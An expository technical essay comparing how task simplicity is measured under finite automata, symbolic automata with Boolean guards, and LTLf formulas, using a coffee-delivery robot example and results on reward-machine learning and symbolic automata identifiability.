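# How the simplest task depends on whether it is written as an automaton, a symbolic automaton or a temporal formula

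## Tasks, traces and three ways to write them

Inferring a task from examples means working out what counts as success from a finite number of recorded runs, each marked as a success or a failure. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting rewards and someone must first specify what earns a reward. It also arises in automata learning, which reconstructs a machine from samples of its behaviour. In both settings, many tasks fit the same examples, and the learner usually chooses the simplest. Which task is simplest can depend on the notation. Three common notations are finite automata that read raw truth assignments, symbolic automata with Boolean formulas on their transitions, and temporal logic formulas.

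### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries coffee around an office building. At every time step its designer records three yes-or-no facts:

- a: the robot holds coffee
- b: the robot is at the manager's desk
- c: the robot is touching a vase

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one time step, and a step's label is the set of propositions true at that step. The label {a, b} means that the robot has coffee, is at the desk and is not touching a vase, while {} means that none of the three facts holds. With n propositions there are 2^n possible labels, so three propositions give 8. A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence of labels. For example, in the trace ⟨{}, {a}, {a, b}⟩, none of the facts holds at first, then the robot has coffee, and then it is at the desk with coffee. This set-up simplifies the running example in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an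 office gridworld where an agent fetches coffee and mail and breaks any decoration it steps on.

A labelling function turns the robot's raw experience into labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example on the same office grid. The agent starts at position (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, and takes two steps down to the office. The labelling function maps these five positions to a trace of five labels: empty, coffee, empty, empty, office. A learner that sees only traces cannot recover the coordinates, so the propositions must capture everything that success depends on. The whole trace is needed because the agent earns the reward in the office only if it went to the coffee machine first, and the last label does not show whether it did.

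A task is the set of traces that count as success. The task "eventually a" contains every trace in which the robot holds coffee in at least one step. Of the 512 traces of length three, 64 never contain a, and the other 448 belong to the task. The task is infinite because it contains traces of every length.

Designers write expressions, but we define the task as this set of traces because the set determines whether each run succeeds. For example, "the robot eventually holds coffee" and "it is not the case that the robot always lacks coffee" are different sentences, but every run satisfies either both or neither. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding observation about agents that plan under uncertainty in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*. If two automata accept the same traces, the best achievable probability of success is the same for both. The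 size of a task, however, depends on how it is written, because an infinite set of traces has no length in symbols or number of states. A task has a size only under a representation, which is a notation together with a rule that gives each expression in it a size.

### Automata over labels

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function that maps each state and input letter to a next state. For tasks, the letters are the labels. The automaton starts in its initial state, reads the trace one label at a time, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state.

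An automaton for "eventually a" needs two states, waiting and done, of which only done is accepting. The labels {}, {b}, {c} and {b, c} lead from waiting back to waiting, while {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c} lead from waiting to done. All eight labels lead from done back to done, which brings the total to sixteen transitions. The automaton treats each label as a separate, unrelated letter, so the list of transitions doesn't record that the four labels leading from waiting to done all contain a.

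### Symbolic automata

An automaton that lists letters one by one needs more transitions as its alphabet grows. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) gives the example of UTF-16 text, where a complete automaton needs 2^16 transitions out of every state. A symbolic automaton avoids the list by putting a predicate, called a guard, on each transition. When the letters are labels, the guard is a Boolean formula over the propositions, such as a, ¬a (not a) or a ∧ ¬c (a and not c), and the automaton takes the transition on every label that makes the formula true.

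For "eventually a", the waiting state has a loop guarded by ¬a and a transition guarded by a to the done state. The done state has a loop guarded by *true*. These three transitions replace the sixteen above.

Guards can overlap or leave gaps, so for a symbolic automaton to be deterministic, *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) requires that in any state, every label satisfies exactly one outgoing guard. An automaton that meets this condition can be converted mechanically into a DFA by replacing each guarded transition with one transition for every label that satisfies the guard. Here ¬a becomes four transitions, a becomes four and *true* becomes eight, which gives the original sixteen. Manginas and colleagues point out that, in general, the number of resulting transitions can be exponential in the number of propositions.

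In a symbolic automaton, a transition with the guard a ∨ b (a or b) can also be written as two transitions between the same states, one guarded by a and the other by b. In *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata*, Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2020) call an automaton normalised if it has at most one transition from any state to any other, and note that this form has fewer transitions but more complicated guards. From here on, "symbolic automaton" means a deterministic, normalised one unless stated otherwise. This convention doesn't settle how much a long guard should add to the automaton's size.

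### Temporal formulas

A formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) has no states. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) build formulas from propositions, the Boolean connectives and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). Two more operators, eventually (F) and always (G), are abbreviations, with F φ standing for *true* U φ and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. If the steps of a trace are numbered from 0 to *last*, the truth of a formula at step i depends on the rest of the trace as follows.

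| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | i < *last*, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ *last* |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ *last* |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rules on a five-step trace in which a holds at steps 0, 1 and 4 and b holds at steps 2 and 3. The formula a U b is true at steps 0 and 1 because a holds until b does. It is also true at steps 2 and 3, because b already holds there and a need not hold. It is false at step 4, where a holds but no b follows. X b is true only at steps 1 and 2. The trace therefore satisfies a U b but not X b.

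At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ, because there is no next step at which φ could be true. So ¬X a and X ¬a are not equivalent, since at the last step the first is true and the second is false. The formula ¬X *true* holds only at the last step, so it can be used to refer to the end of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that some formulas with different meanings in the older logic of infinite traces are equivalent on finite ones. On an infinite trace, G F a means that a is true infinitely often, and F G a means that a is always true from some point on. On a finite trace, both mean only that a is true at the last step.

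In this notation, "eventually a" is F a, or *true* U a without the abbreviation. Anyone measuring formula length has to choose which of the two to count.

Symbolic automata and DFAs over labels cover the same tasks, by the conversion above, but LTLf formulas cover fewer. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, as Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) recall in *DeepDFA*. However, no LTLf formula expresses the task "the trace has even length", one of the counterexamples from De Giacomo and Vardi. An automaton handles this task by switching between two states at every step. Ranking tasks by formula length therefore leaves out some tasks that can be ranked using either kind of automaton.

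Much of the research on learning tasks for agents concerns a relative of the DFA called the reward machine. At each step, this finite-state machine reads a label, changes state accordingly, and outputs a reward (in the general definition, a reward function). It can therefore give different rewards at different points of the trace, whereas a DFA only accepts or rejects the trace.

*LTL and Beyond* (2019) shows how to translate variants of linear temporal logic and regular expressions into reward machines automatically. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine's transition function on individual truth assignments, as for a DFA, but draw the machine with a propositional formula on each edge, as for a symbolic automaton. Both notations describe the same behaviour, but the machine's size depends on which one is used.

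### Why a learner needs a rule of choice

Now suppose that the designer writes no expression and instead marks a few traces as positive (success) or negative (failure). Researchers call these labelled traces, and the mark on the whole trace has nothing to do with the labels inside it. A task is consistent with the labelled traces if it contains every positive one and no negative one. Take four:

- positive: ⟨{}, {a}, {a, b}⟩ and ⟨{a}, {a, b}⟩
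- negative: ⟨{}, {b}⟩ and ⟨{}, {c}⟩

In both successes the robot brings coffee to the desk. In the failures it turns up at the desk without coffee, or bumps into a vase without coffee. "Eventually a" is consistent with all four traces. So is "coffee at the desk at some point", F(a ∧ b), which is perhaps what the designer had in mind. So is "get coffee before ever visiting the desk without it", which is ¬b U a, and so is "get coffee and never touch a vase", F a ∧ G ¬c. The four candidates part ways on traces that the designer never marked:

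| Task | ⟨{a}, {}⟩ | ⟨{b}, {a}⟩ | ⟨{a, c}⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | success | success | success |
| F(a ∧ b) | failure | failure | failure |
| ¬b U a | success | failure | success |
| F a ∧ G ¬c | success | success | failure |

A robot trained on the first candidate may pick up a cup, put it down and stop there, which is consistent with the labelled traces.

Besides the four candidates, infinitely many other tasks are consistent with the marked traces. The longest marked trace has three steps, so removing all traces of exactly k steps from F a, for any k above three, gives a task that treats the marked traces just as F a does. Each k gives a different task. These tasks may look perverse, but they can be written in all three notations. In LTLf, "exactly k steps long" is k − 1 copies of X in front of ¬X *true*. The same holds for any finite collection of labelled traces in which no trace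 carries both marks. The set of positive traces alone is always consistent, and adding all traces of any one length beyond the longest in the collection gives another consistent task. Habermehl and Loulergue use the set of positive traces to explain why consistency is too weak a standard for a learner. An automaton that accepts exactly the positive examples classifies every example correctly without generalising at all.

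Every new labelled trace eliminates some candidates, but the collection of traces stays finite, so the same construction works again at a greater length. Learning theory calls a sample that is good enough a characteristic sample. In the version that Habermehl and Loulergue adopt, the algorithm returns the target language from this sample and still returns it when any number of correctly labelled examples are added. Whether a sample is characteristic therefore depends on the algorithm, whose preferences select the target from the candidates consistent with the sample.

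Learners usually prefer the simplest candidate. The baseline algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) collects the traces that contradict its current guess and infers a new minimal reward machine consistent with them. Parac and colleagues, whose traces come from unreliable sensors, relax the consistency requirement but still favour simplicity. Their learner minimises the length of a logic program plus a penalty for each example the program fails to cover. However, *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that minimal reward machines are not necessarily optimal when the agent observes only part of its environment.

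The rule is appealing because its preference for small expressions excludes perverse candidates without anyone having to forbid them by name. For example, "Get coffee, but not in exactly seventeen steps" needs extra symbols or extra states. The candidates in the table are harder to choose between, because each is short and each is something a designer could sensibly want.

Finding the simplest task requires a way to measure simplicity. The natural measure is the number of states for a DFA, the number of symbols for a temporal formula, and the number of guarded transitions for a symbolic automaton, perhaps adjusted for the size of the guards. The definitions don't guarantee that these measures rank F a, ¬b U a and F(a ∧ b) in the same order.

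## Counting states in automata over raw labels

The smallest DFA has two states for both F a and F(a ∧ b), and three for ¬b U a. A theorem derives these sizes directly from the tasks, so they don't depend on how the automata are drawn.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

A past is any finite sequence of labels that the robot may already have produced, and a continuation is any finite sequence of labels that may come next. Either may be empty. Two pasts are equivalent for a task if, for every continuation, the two extended traces either both belong to the task or both lie outside it. This equivalence divides all pasts into classes. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a DFA for the task exists if and only if there are finitely many classes, and that the smallest DFA has exactly one state per class. This smallest DFA is unique except for the names of its states.

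If two pasts lead a DFA to the same state, it accepts the same continuations after both, so the pasts are equivalent. Pasts that are not equivalent therefore need different states, and a DFA for the task must have at least as many states as there are classes. One state per class is also enough. On reading a label, the automaton moves from the class of the past to the class of that past with the label added, and it accepts in the classes whose members belong to the task.

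For "eventually a", the continuation ⟨{}⟩ separates the pasts ⟨{b}⟩ and ⟨{a}⟩, since ⟨{b}, {}⟩ fails and ⟨{a}, {}⟩ succeeds. No continuation separates two pasts that both lack a, because after either past, a run succeeds exactly when the continuation contains a. The same is true of two pasts that both contain a, because every run that extends either past succeeds. So there are two classes, which are the states waiting and done.

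For ¬b U a, the pasts without a fall into two classes. If the robot has already visited the desk without coffee, no continuation can satisfy the formula. If it has not, fetching coffee will still satisfy it. The pasts that have already satisfied the formula form a third class.

The state count is thus the number of kinds of past that still make a difference to success, and it is a property of the task, not of any particular automaton drawn for it. Suppose a designer draws "eventually a" with three states: waiting, one step with coffee so far, and more than one. A standard procedure reduces these to two. It first separates accepting from rejecting states, then repeatedly splits any group in which some label takes two members to different groups, and finally merges the states that remain grouped together. Here both coffee states accept, and every label takes both of them to a coffee state,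 so they merge. *Inclusive Thermodynamics of Computational Machines* (2022) defines the size of a DFA as its number of states, which is the usual convention in computer science.

### Conventions behind the number

The theorem concerns deterministic automata. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions from the same state for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one path through it ends in an accepting state. Consider the task "a holds at the last step but one". The smallest DFA has four states, because it must keep track of whether a held at each of the last two steps. A nondeterministic automaton needs only three, because one of its paths can treat the current step as the last but one. Smallest nondeterministic automata need not be unique. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021) note in *Inferring Symbolic Automata* that regular languages, the sets of sequences that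 finite automata can accept, are efficiently learnable when represented as DFAs but not as nondeterministic automata. The theorem also assumes that the automaton reads from left to right, and some tasks need far more states in the other direction.

Traces are non-empty, so whether an automaton accepts the empty trace makes no difference to any run. "Always a" needs two states if the automaton may accept the empty trace and three if it must reject it, because the starting state must then reject while the state reached after steps with a must accept. The state counts here use the smaller number.

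Sink states, which an automaton never leaves once it has entered them, matter more. A DFA with a transition for every state and label needs a rejecting sink for runs that are beyond rescue. Some authors leave this state out and let a run fail when it finds no transition. Others also leave out the accepting sink and simply end the run on success. The four candidates from the delivery example then compare as follows:

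| Task | All states counted | Rejecting sink left out | Both sinks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F(a ∧ b) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ¬b U a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| F a ∧ G ¬c | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A learner that counts every state ranks the first two tasks as simplest. If it leaves out the rejecting sink, all four tasks have the same number of states. F a ∧ G ¬c keeps two states even in the last column because a robot that has its coffee can still fail by touching a vase.

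Both ways of counting occur in work on reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues place terminal states outside the machine's set of states, so they describe coffee delivery as a two-state task. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) includes one accepting and one rejecting state in the set, so a task with the same two stages has four states.

The number of states also depends on what determines the reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at each step when it holds coffee. In the simple reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the reward depends on the machine's current state and the label, so one state is enough. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* defines the reward as a function of the machine's states before and after the transition. A one-state machine would then give the same reward at every step, so this task needs two states. The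 general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues output an entire reward function in each state, so one state is enough for any reward that depends only on the environment's current state, the action and the next state.

### The two-state tie

Let f be any Boolean function of the propositions that is true for some labels and false for others. As a plain DFA, the task "eventually f holds" has a state count of two, by the same argument as for "eventually a". Pasts in which f has held are all equivalent, as are pasts in which it has not, and a single label that makes f false separates the two classes.

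Three propositions give 8 labels and so 2^8 = 256 Boolean functions, of which 254 are not constant. Each non-constant function f defines a different task, "eventually f", because a trace of one step succeeds exactly when f is true of its label. All 254 tasks need two states. They include "eventually the robot holds coffee" and "eventually an odd number of the three facts hold", which a designer would hardly consider equally simple. With ten propositions, about 1.8 × 10^308 tasks of this form need two states.

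Other tasks also have two states, such as "never f", "f at the last step" and "f at an odd number of steps". Three propositions give eight labels, and from each of its two states an automaton sends each label to one of two states, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 transition functions. Either state can be the accepting one, which makes 131,072 automata. Removing those that give every trace the same verdict and counting duplicate tasks once leaves 130,304 two-state tasks. Counting is harder for larger automata, and *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, gives asymptotic estimates for n states and k letters.

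The theorem shows why the number of states does not depend on f. States distinguish classes of pasts, and a more complicated f changes only which labels lead from one class to the other. In a symbolic automaton, f would appear as a guard, and its complexity could be counted separately.

### Labels missing from the data

The tie matters most for labels that are absent from the learner's traces. The four marked traces of the delivery example contain five of the eight labels. The other three, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, never occur because the robot touches a vase only once, away from the desk and without coffee. A DFA must still have transitions for them.

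In a task of the form "eventually f", f must be false on {}, {b} and {c} to fit the negative traces, and true on {a}, {a, b} or both to fit the positive ones. This leaves three possibilities on those five labels. On each of the three missing labels, f can be true or false, which gives 2^3 = 8 combinations, so 3 × 8 = 24 of the 254 tasks are consistent with the data. These include F a, F(a ∧ b) and "eventually the robot either holds coffee or touches a vase at the manager's desk". Among two-state tasks of all kinds, 14,304 of 130,304 are consistent.

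More generally, each missing label needs a transition from each of the n states, and each transition can lead to any of the n states, so u missing labels leave n^(n·u) ways to complete the automaton. With two states and three missing labels, there are 64 completions, all the same size and all consistent with the same traces. In one completion of "eventually a", touching a vase while holding coffee sends the robot from done back to waiting, so that it must fetch coffee again, while in another it leaves the state unchanged.

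The state count differs between completions when one of them requires a new state. A cautious designer might want any unfamiliar label to mean permanent failure. For "eventually a", this rule adds a rejecting sink and raises the count from two to three. For ¬b U a, it adds no state because the automaton already has a rejecting sink. Minimising states therefore favours treating an unfamiliar label like a familiar one, but does not determine which one.

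More propositions make the problem worse. The four traces have nine steps altogether, so with ten propositions they could contain at most nine of the 1,024 labels. At least 1,015 labels would be missing, so a two-state automaton would have at least 2^2030 completions.

Something other than the state count must then determine the missing transitions. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) presents a learner that caps the number of states and searches for the machine whose states best predict the next label. Its objective ignores transitions on labels that do not occur in the training traces. In the diagrams of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a missing arrow generally stands for a self-loop with reward 0. A learner that used this default would assume that unfamiliar labels leave the state unchanged and earn no reward. That may be sensible, but it does not follow from the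 rule "fewest states", because sending unfamiliar labels back to the starting state would require no more states.

With few labels and much data, the ambiguity can disappear. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a reward machine from how an expert acts after different histories, without seeing any rewards. The algorithm tries machines with one state, then two, and so on until one fits. In one experiment, a robot had to stack blocks into two configurations in order while avoiding a third. The true machine had four states. More than 1,000 machines fitted the data when the algorithm could use four states, but only one did when it could use three, apart from the names of the states. The true machine was larger because it distinguished success from failure, even though the expert acted at random after both. Each situation here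 carries a single symbol from a short list, so the alphabet doesn't double with every new proposition.

A year later, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), from the same group, removed the labels as well. The learner has to work out both the machine and the symbol for each cell of a grid. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order, histories of up to six steps left 1,152 solutions. Histories of up to nine steps left 36, all of them the true solution with its states and symbols renamed. The longer histories ruled out the other solutions, since minimising the number of states does not distinguish between machines of equal size.

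### States and bits

Fisman and colleagues explain that computer scientists usually measure DFAs by states alone because they treat the alphabet's size as constant, so the rest of the automaton grows at most quadratically with the number of states. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed alphabet of, say, 26 letters, but when the letters are labels, each additional proposition doubles the alphabet.

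Counting bits makes this growth visible. Let n now be the number of states and p the number of propositions. A full transition table has an entry for each of the n states and 2^p labels, and each entry names the next state, which takes log2(n) bits. One further bit per state marks whether it accepts. The total is

n · 2^p · log2(n) + n bits.

For two states, this gives 2 · 8 · 1 + 2 = 18 bits with three propositions and 2 · 1,024 · 1 + 2 = 2,050 bits with ten. "Eventually a" has two states in both cases and depends only on the proposition a.

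Other encodings give similar figures. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* numbers the states so that the accepting ones come last, which lets a single number mark them all. For q states and s symbols, it gives a length of (qs + 4) log q + 2 log s bits. With two states, that is 26 bits for three propositions and 2,072 bits for ten. A better table cannot save much. *Succinct Representation for (Non)Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) derives a lower bound of (σ − 1) n log2(n) bits, plus a term proportional to n, for representing an arbitrary DFA with n states over σ letters. For two states, the bound follows from the count above. A code that uses the same number of bits for each of the 130,304 tasks needs at least 17, one fewer than the table. With ten propositions, it needs at least 2,049.

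When there are many propositions, an enormous number of tasks can therefore be written with two states. Nearly all the information needed to describe one of these tasks goes into distinguishing it from the others, so its full description isn't short.

The number of bits needed for an additional state also depends on the number of propositions. By the table formula, going from two states to three adds about 23 bits with three propositions and about 2,822 bits with ten. This matters to a learner that weighs the size of the automaton against its fit to the data, but not to one that merely prefers fewer states. The two-part code in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* adds the bits for the DFA to the bits needed to pick out the observed sequences from all those of the same length that the DFA accepts. With ten propositions, a third state would be worth adding only if it shortened the description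 of the data by roughly 2,800 bits or more.

For a fixed set of propositions, though, ranking tasks by table length gives the same order as ranking them by number of states, because all automata with n states have tables of the same length. "Eventually a" and "eventually an odd number of the three facts hold" both take 18 bits. To tell them apart, we need an encoding that exploits regularities in the table. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) describes one that writes each state as a string of bits and replaces the table with a circuit that computes the next state. For "eventually a", the state fits in one bit, and a single OR gate computes the next state from the current one and a. "Eventually a and b" also needs an AND gate, and the odd-number task needs a circuit for f that depends on all three propositions.

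## Counting transitions and guards in symbolic automata

A symbolic automaton for "eventually f" has two states whatever f is, but it carries f as a guard, and guards vary in size. In *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, Fisman and colleagues therefore measure a symbolic automaton by its number of states, the largest number of transitions that leave any one state (the largest out-degree), and the size of its largest guard. A guard's size is the number of nodes in its parse tree. Their earlier note on complexity counts one node for each literal (a proposition or its negation) and one for each connective, so the guards a and ¬a both have size 1, and a ∧ ¬c has size 3.

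A guard can grow without limit while the number of states stays the same, unlike the transition table of a DFA over a fixed alphabet. Splitting a long "or" into several transitions shortens the guards but raises the out-degree, and both guard size and out-degree affect running time. To test whether an automaton accepts any trace, an algorithm looks for a path to an accepting state and checks that each guard on the path is satisfied by at least one label. The out-degree limits how many checks each state needs, and the guard size affects how long each check takes.

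The four candidates from the delivery example have these sizes, counting all states. The last column gives the edge count, the total number of transitions in the normalised automaton, including self-loops.

| Task | States | Largest out-degree | Largest guard | Edge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F(a ∧ b) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ¬b U a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| F a ∧ G ¬c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

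The first two tasks have the same number of states but differ in guard size. The last two agree on all three of Fisman and colleagues' numbers and differ only in edge count. For transitions and guards, the three numbers include only the largest number of transitions leaving any one state and the size of the longest guard, so an automaton with one long guard can score the same as an automaton with twenty. Ranking tasks by these numbers also requires deciding how many nodes in a guard are worth one state. Fisman and colleagues don't need such a rule, because they use the numbers to bound the running time of algorithms.

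### Normalised and neat forms

Fisman and colleagues contrast two forms of symbolic automaton. The normalised form has at most one transition from any state to any other. In the neat form, every guard is a conjunction of literals, and two states may have any number of transitions between them. A transition with the guard a ∨ b, for example, becomes two transitions in the neat form, one guarded by a and the other by ¬a ∧ b. The second guard includes ¬a because guards in a deterministic automaton may not overlap.

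A neat automaton is easy to normalise by joining all the guards between the same two states with "or". Converting a normalised automaton to a neat one requires rewriting each guard in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of conjunctions, and making each conjunction a transition. If the original automaton has largest out-degree m and largest guard size l, the neat one can have out-degree as high as m · 2^l. The number of states does not change.

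Some guards really do grow exponentially. Take ten pairs of propositions and a guard that requires at least one from each pair:

(a₁ ∨ b₁) ∧ (a₂ ∨ b₂) ∧ … ∧ (a₁₀ ∨ b₁₀)

This guard has 20 literals and 19 connectives, so its size is 39. There are 2^10 ways to pick one proposition from each pair, and each selection gives a label in which only the picked propositions are true. A conjunction that holds on this label must include all ten picked propositions, because if it left one out, it would also hold on the label without that proposition, where the guard is false. No conjunction can hold on the labels of two different selections, because each label lacks a proposition that the other selection includes. The neat form therefore needs at least 1,024 transitions, while the normalised form needs one.

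Fisman and colleagues nevertheless prefer the neat form for computation and suggest normalising at the end, for instance to draw the result. A conjunction of literals is satisfiable unless it contains some proposition both plain and negated, which is quick to check, whereas no known algorithm efficiently checks the satisfiability of arbitrary Boolean formulas. The standard procedures for combining, determinising and minimising automata join guards only with "and", so they preserve the neat form.

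### Several smallest guards

The task determines the smallest number of states a symbolic automaton can have, by the same argument as for a DFA. It also determines the number of edges in the smallest normalised automaton, which has a single edge from one state to another exactly when some label leads there.

The size of a guard depends on how it is written, not just on which labels satisfy it. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with guards over numbers, where a single interval has size 1. The guard "in [0, 50) or [100, 200), and in [20, 60)" has size 5, but it is equivalent to [20, 50), which has size 1. Choosing the shortest equivalent expression avoids this excess, but several expressions can tie for shortest.

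Their example is a guard over three propositions that is true on exactly 100, 101 and 111, where each digit gives the truth value of one proposition. In the delivery example these are the labels {a}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. One conjunction is not enough, because with three propositions a satisfiable conjunction holds on one, two, four or eight labels, and never on three. Two conjunctions are enough, and there are two ways to choose them:

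- a ∧ ¬b, which covers 100 and 101, and a ∧ b ∧ c, which covers 111
- a ∧ c, which covers 101 and 111, and a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c, which covers 100

Both versions use two transitions and five literals, so neither is smaller. This tie depends on the rule that two transitions to the same state can't overlap. If they could, the guards a ∧ ¬b and a ∧ c would be enough, with four literals in total.

Equivalent normalised guards can also tie in size. For example, "exactly one of a and b" can be written as (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b) or (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b), both of size 7. Such ties don't affect the ranking of tasks, but a learner may return either expression.

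### The price of an odd number

The task "eventually an odd number of the propositions hold" is one of the 254 that tie at two states. The size of its guard depends on the language used to write guards.

The odd-number guard is as long as possible in DNF. If a conjunction left out some proposition, it would hold on two labels that differ only in that proposition, and one of them would contain an even number of true propositions. So every conjunction must mention all n propositions and holds on only one label. Half of the 2^n labels contain an odd number of true propositions, so the guard needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions. The "even number" guard, for staying in the waiting state, needs as many. A neat automaton for this task therefore has 2^n transitions out of the waiting state, the same number as the DFA.

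Formulas that freely nest "and" and "or" are smaller. If the propositions are split into two halves, the number of true propositions is odd when it is odd in one half and even in the other. The formula must cover both ways this can happen, so each half appears twice, and doubling the number of propositions multiplies the number of literals by four. Three propositions take 10 literals and 9 connectives, for a size of 19.

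A binary decision diagram (BDD) tests the propositions one at a time in a fixed order and branches on whether each is true. Branches that leave the same question to decide share a node. To decide whether an odd number of propositions are true, the diagram only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. It needs one node for the first proposition and two for each later one, or 2n − 1 nodes for n propositions.

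Finally, guards might include the connective "exclusive or" (⊕), which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. The guard is then a ⊕ b ⊕ c, with size 5. In general, it has n literals and n − 1 connectives, so its size is again 2n − 1.

Here are four tasks of the form "eventually f" with three propositions. All have two states.

| f | Conjunctions: transitions leaving the waiting state | Guard size with ∧ and ∨ | BDD nodes | Guard size with ⊕ added |
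|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all three hold | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| at least two hold | 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| an odd number hold | 8 | 19 | 5 | 5 |

In the first three guard languages, the odd-number task ranks last for simplicity. With ⊕ available, it ties with "all three hold" and becomes simpler than "at least two hold". Finding shorter formulas could not remove this reversal. Adding a makes the odd-number guard true for some labels and false for others, so a formula built from "and" and "or" must contain a both plain and negated. The same goes for b and c, so the formula needs at least six literals and has size at least 11, which is more than the 9 for "at least two hold".

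The gaps widen quickly as the number of propositions grows. With ten propositions, the odd-number guard has 512 conjunctions and size 10,239 in DNF, and size 223 if the formula is built by halving. The BDD has 19 nodes, and the formula with ⊕ has size 19. Guard size distinguishes the tasks that tie at two states, but how it ranks them depends on the choice of connectives.

The application can determine how to measure a guard. In the automata of Manginas and colleagues, a neural network assigns a probability to each proposition, so the program has to compute at every step how likely each guard is to hold. Adding up the probabilities of all satisfying labels would be slow, so they compile each guard once into a circuit. The calculation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which makes that size the natural measure of a guard.

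### Labels the learner has not seen

In the delivery example, 24 tasks of the form "eventually f" fit the four marked traces. Only one of them has a guard of size 1, namely a, so it is the simplest by guard size. This guard also determines the three missing labels: {a, c} and {a, b, c} count as success, and {b, c} does not. With ten propositions, the same guard still determines every missing label.

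A short guard generalises because it ignores every proposition it doesn't mention. Mentioning c adds at least two nodes, so a learner that minimises guard size treats touching a vase as irrelevant until a trace shows otherwise, which may be wrong. Three guards of size 3 also fit the traces: a ∧ b, a ∧ ¬b and a ∧ ¬c. If the designer meant a ∧ b, one more negative trace, ⟨{a}⟩, is enough to correct the learner, because a ∧ b is then the only guard of size 3 or less that fits. If the designer meant a ∧ ¬c, the learner needs a negative trace in which the robot holds coffee only while touching a vase.

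Some tasks still tie after guard size is counted. "Coffee at the last step" also fits the four traces, and both it and "eventually a" have two states, at most two transitions out of any state, and guards of size 1. By edge count, "eventually a" is simpler, with three edges against four, because it has no transition from its done state back to the other state.

### Learning guards from examples

Fisman and colleagues ask when a learner can recover a symbolic automaton efficiently. In their main model, the learner receives a finite sample of marked traces and must return an automaton consistent with it in polynomial time. Every target must also have a characteristic sample of polynomial size from which the learner recovers it. They call a class of automata efficiently identifiable if a polynomial-time algorithm can also construct this sample from the target automaton. This last condition can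 fail even when characteristic samples are small. They describe a class of tasks for which two examples always make a characteristic sample, but no algorithm can find those examples for every task, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

DFAs are efficiently identifiable, and so are symbolic automata over what Fisman and colleagues call a monotonic algebra. The letters of such an algebra are ordered, as temperatures or speeds are, and its basic guards are intervals. The proof uses the smallest letter in each interval to represent the whole interval. For example, suppose an automaton accepts a sequence of numbers if some number is below 100 and every later number is below 200. The relevant letters are 0, 100 and 200, and an ordinary DFA over these three has a characteristic sample of seven sequences: the empty sequence, 0, 100, 200, (0, 0), (0, 100) and (0, 200).

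The learner reverses this construction. It first discards sequences with superfluous letters, such as 150, which behaves like 100. It then infers a DFA from the rest and extends each letter into an interval that runs up to the next letter with a different destination. In another example, the letters 0, 100, 400 and 500 lead to one state, and 150 and 200 to another. The guards become "below 150 or at least 400" and "from 150 up to 400", which also cover letters not in the list, such as 120. Over such an order the smallest guards are unique as well, because any set of numbers that a guard can describe splits into maximal intervals in only one way.

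Propositions have no such order. Fisman and colleagues prove that symbolic automata with propositional guards are not efficiently identifiable unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For any Boolean formula, consider the automaton that accepts exactly the one-step traces whose label satisfies the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the characteristic sample must contain a positive trace to distinguish it from *false*. If it is unsatisfiable, there are no positive traces. An efficient way to construct samples would therefore give an efficient test for satisfiability, which is the standard example of a hard problem. The obstacle in this proof is producing the examples. With ten propositions, someone can try all 1,024 labels, so the result matters only when there are many propositions.

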